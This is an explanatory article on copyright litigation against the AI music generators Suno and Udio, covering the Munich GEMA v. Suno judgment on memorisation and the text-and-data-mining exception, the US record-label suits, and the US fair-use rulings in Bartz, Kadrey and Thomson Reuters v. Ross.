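# GEMA v. Suno and the American record-label lawsuits against Suno and Udio

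## The companies, the rights in a song and the two legal defences

Suno and Udio are American companies whose services turn a short written request into a finished recording of a song. Since June 2024, rightsholders have sued both companies for copying existing music to build those services. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) has given the only judgment so far on whether the copying was lawful. GEMA, a German society of songwriters and music publishers, brought the case, and the court held on 31 July that Suno had infringed the copyright in six songs. The judgment was not immediately final, and Suno said it was considering an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026).

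In the United States, the major record labels have sued both Suno and Udio. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno* reports that independent artists have also sued them in proposed class actions. Some of the labels' claims ended in licensing deals, and no court has ruled on fair use, the main defence, in the rest. A ruling is some way off because, in the older of two label cases against Suno, the motions that could decide the matter without a trial are not due until 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

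### The parties

Suno is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Former colleagues from the AI firm Kensho Technologies launched a test version of its generator in July 2023, according to UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). Anyone can register and make ten songs a day for free. By the Munich court's figures, subscribers can make 500 songs a month for 10 dollars or 2,000 for 30 dollars, and can use them commercially. More than ten million people had tried the service by May 2024. The Munich case concerns versions 3.5 and 4, both from 2024. Suno has since begun training on music licensed from Warner (Boisvert, 2026, *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*), but Universal and Sony argue that its v6 models also rely on unlicensed recordings (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

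Udio, whose corporate name is Uncharted Labs, offers the same kind of service. Udio told a court in its defence that users had released its outputs commercially and that a prominent producer had sampled one of them. In a complaint against the company, Sony (2026) cites that statement as evidence that the outputs compete with ordinary records.

GEMA is a collecting society, which licenses works and collects royalties for many songwriters and publishers at once. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, it represents more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany and over two million rightsholders worldwide. Suno was the second AI company GEMA sued, after OpenAI. GEMA won the OpenAI case, which was about song lyrics, in the same court on 11 November 2025 (the date given by its law firm, RAUE), and OpenAI appealed. In the Suno case, the court relied on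 a jurisdiction rule in the German Collecting Societies Act to hear claims about copying that took place in America. Labels and publishers suing on their own cannot use that rule, as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) points out.

The major labels are Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group. They sign and promote performers, and they sell and license recordings. Black (2025), in *UMG's Settlement With AI Music Platform May Prove Precedential In Copyright Cases*, calls Universal the largest label in the world. All three sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York on 24 June 2024. Warner has since settled with both companies, and Universal has settled with Udio. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and only Sony is still suing Udio.

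### Two copyrights in one song

Alphaville's 1980s hit "Forever Young", written by Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd and Frank Mertens, is one of the six songs in the Munich case. Its melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement make up a musical work. The rights in that work first belong to the songwriters, who usually share them with a publisher. Alphaville's studio recording of the song is protected separately and has a separate owner, usually a record label. A wedding band that plays "Forever Young" uses the musical work but not the recording. Someone who copies the audio file of Alphaville's performance copies both.

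GEMA based its claim on rights in the musical works. Lyrics, the sole subject of the OpenAI case, were not at issue. The writers of the six songs had transferred rights to GEMA under its general membership contracts, and between September 2024 and October 2025 most of them, or people acting for them, also signed supplementary agreements that expressly covered use in AI systems. One of the three writers of "Forever Young" did not sign, but in early 2026 the other two authorised GEMA to seek an injunction in its own name. For "Mambo No. 5", GEMA relied only on an arranger's rights in the chorus.

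The labels are suing over sound recordings. Universal's list includes Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", and its claim concerns Berry's recorded performance, regardless of who owns the composition. The first Suno case covers 560 recordings. A second, which Universal and Sony filed in September 2026, adds 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

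The copyright in a recording is narrower than the copyright in the musical work. Under Section 114(b) of the American Copyright Act, the owner of a recording can object to the reuse of its actual sounds but not to a new recording that only imitates them. A songwriter can object to a recognisable copy of the tune, whoever sings it. An AI-made song with Alphaville's melody and an invented voice could therefore infringe the musical work without infringing the recording. This helps to explain why UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment direct their claims at the copying of recordings for training. They say they do not currently allege that Suno's outputs themselves infringe, but they reserve the right to do so if later evidence shows that the outputs contain parts of the originals.

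### How a music generator learns and produces songs

The judgment of the Munich Regional Court I gives a fairly detailed account of how Suno built its models. Suno assembled millions of recordings in the United States. It needed complete recordings because a model cannot learn from excerpts how a piece develops over several minutes. The company gathered titles, genres and lyrics from public websites and attached them to the matching audio. Software then cut the audio into segments of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and converted each into a token, a small unit consisting only of numbers that record properties such as loudness, timbre and whether a voice is present. This conversion is designed to discard some detail.

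Training starts from a set of parameters with random values. Software adjusts these numbers over billions of calculations based on the training data, and the finished set is the model. The model holds no audio files, and the central technical dispute in Munich was whether it holds songs in some other form. Suno argued that the parameters reflect only general patterns, while GEMA argued that they retained the six works. The court agreed with GEMA.

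In America, Suno has given a shorter account of its methods that is consistent with this. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno admitted in October 2026 that it had trained its models on millions of sound recordings.

To get a song out, a user types a prompt. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original words of "Forever Young", its title and the style "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno's system then uses two kinds of model:

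- A transformer calculates, for every token that could come next, how probable that token is. A separate step picks one of them, and this step can involve chance.
- A diffusion model has learned to tell music from noise. It estimates how much noise a signal contains, removes part of it and repeats the process until little noise is left.

The calculations inside both models always give the same result for the same input. The system then makes random choices, so two people with identical prompts can receive different songs. Within seconds the user has two recordings to play, download or publish.

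### Stream-ripping and the rolling cipher

A streaming site lets people play music as the data arrives, without giving them a lasting copy. Stream-ripping means saving a permanent copy of the stream. YouTube's terms generally prohibit it, and the site offers a restricted download function only to paying subscribers.

YouTube also has a technical obstacle called the rolling cipher. Every video has one address for the page that the viewer sees and another for the underlying media file. YouTube hides the file's address with an algorithm that it changes frequently, which makes it hard for ordinary users and outside services to fetch the file directly.

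In the Munich case, neither side disputed that Suno had ripped the six songs from YouTube by bypassing its rolling cipher. Udio has admitted that it "obtained audio data from YouTube for use as training data", as Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio's 'confidential' data* reports.

How a company got its copies can matter as much as what it did with them. Under German law, it bears on whether the company had lawful access to the music. American law separately prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a work (17 U.S.C. 1201(a)), and the labels contend that fair use is not a defence to such a claim. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) outlines Udio's reply that the YouTube system restricts copying but does not control access. The judge let Sony's claim go forward in April 2026 but wanted more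 facts before deciding that point, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*.

### Fair use and the text-and-data-mining exception

Copying a protected work normally requires permission. Suno and Udio had none for the music at issue, so they need a rule that excuses the copying.

The American rule is fair use, in 17 U.S.C. 107. The section begins with examples of uses that may qualify, among them criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. A court then considers four factors:

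1. the purpose and character of the use, and in particular whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, where creative works such as songs receive stronger protection than factual ones;
3. how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
4. what the use does to the value of the work or to its market, including markets that the owner has yet to enter.

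The statute assigns no weights to the four fair-use factors, and the Supreme Court has described fair use as an "equitable rule of reason". The defendant has to prove fair use, but can lose on one factor and still win overall. Much of the argument under the first factor is about whether the new use substitutes for the original. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is likely to count against the defendant under this factor, unless there is another justification for the copying.

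Germany has no general defence of this kind. What Suno invoked there was Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which carries out Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. The section permits copying for text and data mining on these conditions:

- The copying must serve automated analysis of digital works, with the aim of extracting information such as patterns, trends and correlations.
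- The person copying must have lawful access to the works.
- The rightsholder must not have reserved this use. For works available online, a reservation counts only if it is machine-readable.

Whoever makes the copies must also delete them once they are no longer needed for the analysis. GEMA had published a reservation of rights for its whole repertoire on its website.

Fair use is an open standard, and its application depends on the facts of each case. Germany's Section 44b is a closed exception that protects a company only if it meets every condition, however useful its product may be. A profitable company that meets them all has stronger protection than it would have in America, because Section 44b contains no test of commercial purpose or market harm. Rightsholders can prevent the German exception from applying by making a valid reservation in advance, but a notice on a website cannot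 rule out fair use.

The open standard of fair use leads to delay. Suno pleaded fair use on 1 August 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc*, and the motions on that defence are not due until almost three years later. A closed exception should be easier to apply, but its terms can also be disputed. For instance, a court still has to decide whether a model that can reproduce a song is the product of "analysis".

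The applicable defence depends on where the copying happened, not on which country's court hears the case. Suno trained its model in the United States and stored the finished model on servers in Germany for its German users. The Munich judges therefore applied American fair use to the training, and German law to the model and the songs it generated.

### Timeline

- **24 June 2024:** Universal, Sony and Warner sue Suno in Boston and Udio in New York.
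- **1 August 2024:** Suno files its answer in Boston and pleads fair use.
- **21 January 2025:** GEMA sues Suno in Munich.
- **October 2025:** Universal settles with Udio.
- **11 November 2025:** The Munich court rules for GEMA against OpenAI over song lyrics.
- **November 2025:** Warner settles with Udio.
- **25 November 2025:** Warner and Suno announce a settlement and a licence.
- **9 March 2026:** The Munich court hears GEMA's case against Suno, according to the trade site PPC Land.
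- **15 April 2026:** A New York judge allows Sony's anti-circumvention claim against Udio to proceed.
- **June 2026:** The American Federation of Musicians sues Universal and Warner, as reported in Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).
- **Late June 2026:** The New York judge refuses to let Sony add 30,442 works to the 333 in its Udio case, as reported in MLex's *US judge rejects Sony's request to expand AI copyright case against Udio* (2026).
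- **July 2026:** Sony files a second suit against Udio, as reported by Moon (2026), in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*.
- **23 July 2026:** GEMA launches a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files for AI developers.
- **31 July 2026:** The Munich court rules for GEMA against Suno.
- **25 August 2026:** Universal and Sony file an amended complaint against Suno that includes an anti-circumvention claim.
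- **18 September 2026:** Universal and Sony file their second suit against Suno.
- **20 October 2026:** Suno answers the second suit and again pleads fair use.
- **30 October 2026:** Suno asks the court to pause the second suit until it has ruled on fair use in the first.
- **1 December 2026:** A judge orders Udio to give Sony a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026).

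## Why the Munich court refused the text-and-data-mining exception

In the German part of the case, Suno argued that its models contained no copies of songs and that, if they did, Section 44b, the German text-and-data-mining exception, permitted them. The Munich court, LG München I, relied on recognisable melodies in the outputs to find that the models had memorised all six songs, meaning that they retained the songs in a form from which they could be reproduced. The court rejected the exception for two reasons. It held that keeping a song in a model is not a way of analysing it, and that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had ripped them from YouTube. Either reason is enough to defeat the exception, so Suno would have to overturn both on appeal.

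Section 44b mattered only for the models on servers in Germany, since the court judged the copying in America under American law.

### Dataset, model and output

German scholars disagree about whether Section 44b covers works that a model retains. The court said this was partly because they assume different facts. It distinguished three stages, partly following a 2024 judgment of the Hamburg Regional Court about LAION, a German non-profit that builds datasets for AI training.

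| Stage | What happens | The Munich court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Building the dataset | The developer extracts works and converts them into a machine-readable format | Section 44b covers these copies in principle, but GEMA's claims under German law did not concern them |
| Training | Software analyses the data and adjusts the model's parameters | Extracting patterns needs no permission, but Section 44b does not cover a work that stays in the model |
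| Use | Users enter prompts and receive outputs | Suno relied on a different exception, for temporary copies, and lost |

Section 44a makes an exception for temporary copies that have no economic significance of their own. While Suno's system is still generating a song, copies of it sit on a server and in the memory of the user's device. The court held that these copies do have economic significance, because they let users listen at once instead of waiting several minutes, which helps Suno keep customers.

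The court agreed with AI developers on one general point, that the mining exception applies to AI training. It concluded that EU lawmakers knew about training when they adopted the directive behind Section 44b, because the European Commission had published a policy paper on AI a year earlier, in April 2018. The directive's preamble also says that mining should help to develop new technologies, and the explanatory notes to the German statute mention machine learning. The court cited the Hamburg Court of Appeal, which had applied the exception to AI training in its LAION decision of 10 December 2025 (5 U 104/24).

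### Why a song in a model is not analysis

The court's first ground follows from the exception's purpose. Copyright protects a composition but not information about it, such as its key or how often a chord recurs, so anyone may extract that information. To do so by computer, however, a developer usually has to copy the song first, by converting it into another format or loading it into memory. Section 44b permits these preparatory copies because they serve only the analysis and do not interfere with how songwriters earn money from their work. The law gives songwriters no payment for the copies for the same reason.

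The Munich court held that the exception did not cover the songs memorised in Suno's parameters, because these copies served no further analysis and interfered with the songwriters' right to exploit their work. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* calls the copies an end result, not a preparatory step. Article 4 of the directive covers only copies made "for the purposes of text and data mining", and the court considered this wording clear. The court did accept that statistical relationships across many songs, which parameters may also record, are the "patterns" Section 44b mentions.

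Suno raised several objections:

- It cited the explanatory notes to a 2017 German law as evidence that the exception was meant to cover every copy that arises alongside mining. The court replied that those notes concerned an older rule, limited to scientific research. It also doubted that notes to a national law could settle the meaning of an EU directive.
- The court considered whether it could extend the exception by analogy, on the theory that lawmakers had overlooked memorisation. It refused because the interests at stake were not comparable. The directive assumes that mining does rightsholders only minimal harm, whereas a free right to keep whole songs in a model would leave them without protection or pay.
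- Suno said that a narrow reading violated its freedom to run a business and its users' freedom of information and of art. The court answered that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects intellectual property. Other companies could still offer models that did not infringe, and Suno could take a licence.

The suggestion that AI companies can simply take a licence is open to challenge. In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society*, written for a pending EU case, copyright scholars warn that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy. Multinationals from outside Europe would then sell AI as a service, and creators might still have no say over the use of their work and no fair share of the revenue. This policy argument does not explain how a copy that remains after the analysis could serve the analysis, which Suno needs to show under the exception's present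 wording.

A more serious difficulty is that developers may be unable to prevent memorisation. The court said that if current technology cannot prevent it, Section 44b does not cover training on copyrighted works. This is hard to reconcile with the court's view that the exception applies to AI training. If every large model memorises something, a developer could lawfully collect the data but could hardly ever use the exception for the resulting model. The court answered that developers create the risk of memorisation, and that rightsholders should not have to bear it alone.

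The court had already taken the same view of song lyrics in GEMA's case against OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The earlier ruling adds little independent support because the same chamber decided both cases, as their case numbers show. A higher court may review the reasoning in OpenAI's appeal before it decides any appeal by Suno.

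### What remains lawful

Under the judgment, Section 44b could still excuse the copying needed to prepare a dataset if the developer accessed the works lawfully and the model learned only patterns, so that it contained no copies. The developer would also have to meet the exception's other conditions, including deleting the dataset copies. Suno kept backups of its training data, but the court did not have to decide whether these would have met the German rule on deletion, because Suno had built the dataset in America.

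How much freedom this gives developers depends on how easily a rightsholder can prove memorisation. GEMA proved it with prompts that the court regarded as simple and open-ended, although they contained the original lyrics. Morrison Foerster expect this finding to be a focus of any appeal. If a higher court decided that the lyrics had steered the model towards the melodies, that would weaken the evidence of memorisation, and therefore the first ground for refusing the exception, but it would not affect the ground of unlawful access.

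### Lawful access

The Munich court gave two examples of lawful access: the work is freely available on the internet, or the user has a licence. A developer who unlawfully gets past a barrier does not have lawful access, and Suno had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher to download the six songs.

The court classed the cipher as an effective technical measure under Section 95a of the German Copyright Act, citing a November 2024 decision of the Hamburg Court of Appeal (5 U 54/23). Suno disputed that the cipher was effective, but the court replied that Suno's success in bypassing it did not prove it ineffective, because a measure that nobody could bypass would need no legal protection.

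This ground is simpler than the first because it does not depend on what the model retained. A developer that relied on Section 44b for copies it had ripped from YouTube would lose here even if its model had memorised nothing. A company that bought its recordings or trained on files offered for free download would not have this problem, though it could still lose on memorisation.

The court's reading is open to a reasonable objection. Section 44b requires that the work be lawfully accessible, and anyone could hear these songs without paying. The cipher prevented downloading, and the court dealt with this by referring to access "for downloading", words that Section 44b does not contain. The court's reading lets a website keep miners out with a technical barrier even if nobody has validly reserved their rights, although the statute has a separate rule for reservations. In the court's favour,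 mining requires a file, and permission to listen to a stream has never included permission to keep a copy. Section 95a also protects measures against both access and copying, so Suno had bypassed a protected barrier whether the cipher controlled access or copying.

### The unresolved dispute over reservations

The parties also disputed whether anyone had validly reserved the right to mine the songs. Besides the notice on its own website, GEMA pointed to three reservations that it said YouTube had made:

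1. YouTube's robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which parts of a site they may visit, barred crawlers.
2. YouTube's terms of use prohibited scraping, meaning the automated collection of content.
3. The rolling cipher itself told machines that downloading was forbidden.

GEMA also argued that Suno bore the burden of proof and would have to show where it had obtained each work and whether anyone had reserved rights there. Suno contested GEMA's arguments. The Munich court did not rule on them in its reasoning on Section 44b because it had already refused the exception on other grounds.

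Suno said that it had taken the six songs only from YouTube, between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, and that neither the videos nor the rest of the site carried a reservation. It said the robots.txt file did not contain the relevant command, a ban on file downloads, until at least June 2025. It also argued that YouTube held only a non-exclusive licence and could not reserve rights on the songwriters' behalf, and that GEMA had not shown that it had authorised YouTube to do so. Suno said GEMA's own notice was not machine-readable and that a program collecting music from YouTube would never find it. Suno argued that GEMA had to prove a machine-readable reservation for each song at the time of copying.

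The Hamburg Court of Appeal's LAION decision partly helps Suno. A photographer had sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a photo agency's website to build a dataset of images and captions. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading, but the court ruled for LAION. It held that a prohibition in ordinary prose was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. Suno can raise the same objection to GEMA's website notice and YouTube's terms of use. The objection is weaker for copies made in 2023 and 2024, because software had become much better at reading prose. It does not apply to a robots.txt file, which is written to give instructions to software.

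The Hamburg and Munich decisions are compatible on the main issue. In the Hamburg case, LAION had built a dataset, and the photographer's claim did not concern what a trained model retained. The Munich court accepted that Section 44b covers preparatory copying of that kind. Hamburg's reading therefore helps companies that compile datasets from openly available material, but it does little for a company whose model can reproduce a song.

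### The AI Act

Suno's other argument relied on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including reservations of rights under the mining exception, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Suno argued that a provider who publishes the summary has done everything copyright law requires and needs no licence. It said these duties would otherwise make no sense, because they presuppose that companies may sell models in the EU without licensing all the training material.

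The Munich court rejected Suno's argument based on the EU AI Act. The duties Suno relied on had applied only since 2 August 2025, after its infringement, and in the court's view they would not have helped Suno anyway. The Act refers to the mining exception in the copyright directive but does not change its scope, and according to its preamble, the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright. The training summary is meant to help rightsholders find out what a company used so that they can enforce their rights, but Suno's reading would have made it a way for companies to escape those rights.

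The court also rejected Suno's reliance on the code of practice that accompanies the Act. According to the code's copyright chapter, following it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights".

Suno was right that the Act implies some unlicensed training is lawful, since it would be odd to require companies to respect reservations if they needed a licence for every work anyway. But the Munich court had already accepted that the mining exception applies to training. Suno had to establish that the exception also covers a song that stays in the model, and the Act does not state this.

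### Like Company and the European Court of Justice

Section 44b implements an EU directive, so the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on its meaning. National courts can refer questions to it, but generally only courts whose decisions cannot be appealed must do so. The Munich court, a court of first instance, ruled without waiting for the Court of Justice to decide a pending case that raised the same issue.

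That case is *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), the first on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. A Budapest court referred four questions, including whether training a language model copies press articles and whether the mining exception covers it. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion, which does not bind the judges, on 3 November 2026. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports that he recommends declining to answer both training questions. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" covered by press publishers' special right.

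In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) still discusses training, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He writes that using works to train a language model "involves acts of reproduction". He also applies the three-step test, under which an exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm rightsholders. He concludes that the test gives no reason to read the mining exception more narrowly for training.

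This fits the Munich court's view that the exception applies to training in general. It would conflict with the judgment only if the same reasoning extended to works that a finished model can reproduce, because the Munich court found that keeping those works harms their exploitation.

Szpunar's opinion gives some support to the Munich court on lawful access. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that under his approach, scraping articles from behind a paywall can breach publishers' rights. The parallel with YouTube is imperfect because a paywall stops people from reading the article, while the rolling cipher lets everyone hear the song and only hinders downloading.

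On 16 November 2026, when the Court of Justice had not yet ruled, Schrepel (2026) criticised the opinion's economics in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and objects that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain with AI companies. His criticism also applies to reservations of rights, because they are of little use to a songwriter who needs to be on YouTube.

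If the EU Court of Justice follows Szpunar on admissibility, it will decide the case before it without giving a binding answer on training. The Munich court's reading of Article 4 would then stand until a higher German court rejected it or the EU court received a better case. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society* had urged the EU court to be cautious, partly because the facts of the case before it were unclear. The facts in GEMA's case are much clearer, since Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs or that its system had produced the outputs. If GEMA's case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, that court would normally have to refer the question to the EU court, unless it considered the answer obvious or could decide the case without it.

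## American rulings on fair use in AI training

Suno's defence for its copying in America is fair use, but no American court has decided how fair use applies to a music generator, so the parties in Munich, Boston and New York argue from cases about text. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled two days apart that companies could train language models on copyrighted books. They disagreed about whether copyright law recognises the harm from large numbers of AI-made books. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a legal search engine on a rival's editorial summaries. A fourth case, about song lyrics, is undecided. All four reached the judges on motions for summary judgment, which let a court decide without a trial when the material facts are not in dispute.

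### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for copying their books. Anthropic had wanted a large permanent library. It first downloaded a pirated dataset of 196,640 books, then at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis in June 2021 and at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It trained its models on books from this library and kept the books whether or not it planned to train on them again.

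In the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* of 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup judged the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately. He found the training fair:

1. **Purpose:** The models learned from the books in order to write new text, much as a reader learns to write. Alsup called this "spectacularly" transformative, as ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* notes.
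2. **Nature of the works:** The books were creative, which counted against Anthropic.
3. **Amount:** Anthropic copied entire books, but training needs a great deal of text and none of the copied text reached the public.
4. **Market:** The training copies did not replace sales of the books. The authors also claimed the fees they could have charged for training licences. Alsup answered that this market "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", in a passage that Kilpatrick Townsend quote.

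The authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Anthropic ran filtering software between the model and its users to prevent this. Alsup said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case, and that the authors could still bring one if such outputs appeared. He assumed, as the authors alleged, that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books, and he still found the training fair. The Munich court, applying German law, treated a retained copy as an infringement in itself.

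Alsup also allowed the scanning of purchased books, because each digital copy replaced a paper one and Anthropic did not distribute it. He found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic argued that the later training justified the downloads, but Alsup held that keeping a general library was a separate use. He doubted that any company could justify taking a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it. Buying a copy later did not undo the infringement, although it might reduce the damages.

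The claims over the pirated books were heading for trial when the parties settled in August 2025 for around 1.5 billion dollars, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. That is about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly 480,000 books. The settlement covers only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works. It gives the company no licence for future training, and the sum is a poor guide to what such a licence would cost. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning on training.

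### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had first tried to license books from publishers, according to Publishers Weekly. It then took them from "shadow libraries", online collections that offer copyrighted works for free. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) says that Meta trained the models further to stop them memorising and repeating certain text. Testers could not get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them.

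In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on 25 June. He held that training Llama on books was highly transformative, since people read books for entertainment or instruction, while Llama can edit an email, translate a passage or write code. The creative nature of the books favoured the authors. Meta had copied the books in full, but he considered this reasonable for its purpose.

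Most of the decision concerns the fourth factor. The plaintiffs argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but Chhabria found the amounts too small to matter. The plaintiffs also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because anyone who relies on fair use has by definition not paid for that use. He and Alsup agreed on this point.

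The judge thought the authors could have won with a third argument, that Llama would fill the market with competing books, but they had left it out of both their complaint and their own motion. Meta had submitted expert evidence that Llama had not reduced sales of the authors' books. *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* (Chauvet and Lam, 2025) explains that the authors needed a decisive win on the fourth factor because the use was so transformative. The judge wrote that they had "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (quoted in Sookman, 2025).

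Chhabria stressed that the ruling was narrow. It bound only the thirteen authors, because they had not sued on behalf of a class. He wrote that it established only that these authors had made the wrong arguments and had not built a record to support the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful.

The two judges also differed on how piracy fits into the fair use analysis (Ballard Spahr, 2025). Chhabria regarded the downloads as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose. Piracy could still count against a company, for instance if its downloads helped to keep the pirate sites going, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of this. Their case continued on a narrower claim about the downloading, including whether Meta had shared pirated files with other users while downloading them.

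Two days later, Chhabria dismissed another claim, that Meta had stripped copyright notices from the books. That claim could succeed only if Meta was concealing or assisting an infringement, and he had just found that the training did not infringe. The anti-circumvention claims against Suno and Udio rest on a different section of the same statute. That section bans bypassing access controls even when no infringement occurs, so this part of *Kadrey* does little to help the two companies.

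### Market dilution

Market dilution is the theory that large numbers of AI-made works harm the market for the originals even where no output copies them. Courts usually look for a more direct substitute under the fourth factor, such as a pirated copy or an unauthorised sequel. Chhabria reasoned that an author also loses a sale when a buyer picks an AI-made thriller over a human-written one, and that enough lost sales would weaken the incentive to write, which copyright exists to protect. He knew of no earlier use that was both so transformative and so able to produce works that compete with the ones it copied.

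Chhabria expected the damage to be uneven. Famous novelists might hardly notice, he said, but AI books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed" (quoted in Publishers Weekly). He considered genre fiction more exposed than news reporting, because a model cannot report an event it has no information about. He included songs among the works that AI could produce in endless amounts. He also thought that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows these cases, points out that such remarks were dicta, which means the decision did not depend on them and other courts need not follow them.

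Alsup had dismissed the same worry in *Bartz*. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works, and said copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because a language model lets one person produce countless books with very little effort, which teaching a child to write does not.

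Both have a point. Copyright has never stopped a novelist from learning Christie's methods and attracting her readers. But Anthropic and Meta made complete copies of the books, so they needed a defence, and the statute requires courts to consider the effect of that use on the market. Chhabria's reading fits the wording better, but it leaves plaintiffs with the problem of proving which harm came from copying their works and which harm AI would have caused anyway, for example if the developer had used only licensed or out-of-copyright books.

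The US Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory six weeks earlier, in the pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*, released on 9 May 2025. The Office acknowledged that the theory was "uncharted territory", but argued that the statute covers any effect on the potential market, and that the speed and scale of AI output seriously threaten the market for similar works. It also counted lost licence fees as harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, a view both California judges rejected.

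The Office expected some uses of works in training to be fair, such as non-commercial research that does not reproduce the works in its outputs. It said that commercial use of vast numbers of works to make competing material, especially after illegal access, goes beyond the established limits of fair use. It also said that a model's weights may themselves be infringing copies where the model has memorised a work. The Office's views do not bind the courts, which can adopt them only so far as they find them persuasive.

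### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, sold a search engine for lawyers. Users typed a question in ordinary language and got back passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, the established competitor. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion.

Ross trained its system on about 25,000 memos from a contractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, with labels showing how well each passage answered the question. The contractor's writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and held in February 2025 that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. According to Jenner & Block, he reversed his 2023 decision, which had left fair use to a jury. He found that the first and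 fourth fair use factors favored Thomson Reuters and that the second and third, which he considered less important, favored Ross.

| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: training | *Ross*: trial court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| Nature of the works | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| Amount | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
| Market | Fair | Unfair | Fair, for lack of evidence | Unfair |
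| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

The Third Circuit appeals court upheld the result on 29 September 2026. In Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only for training and never showed them to customers. The court replied that training was an intermediate step towards a product with much the same purpose, which made the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

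Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). The Supreme Court accepts few cases, but if it took this one, it would rule for the first time on fair use in AI training.

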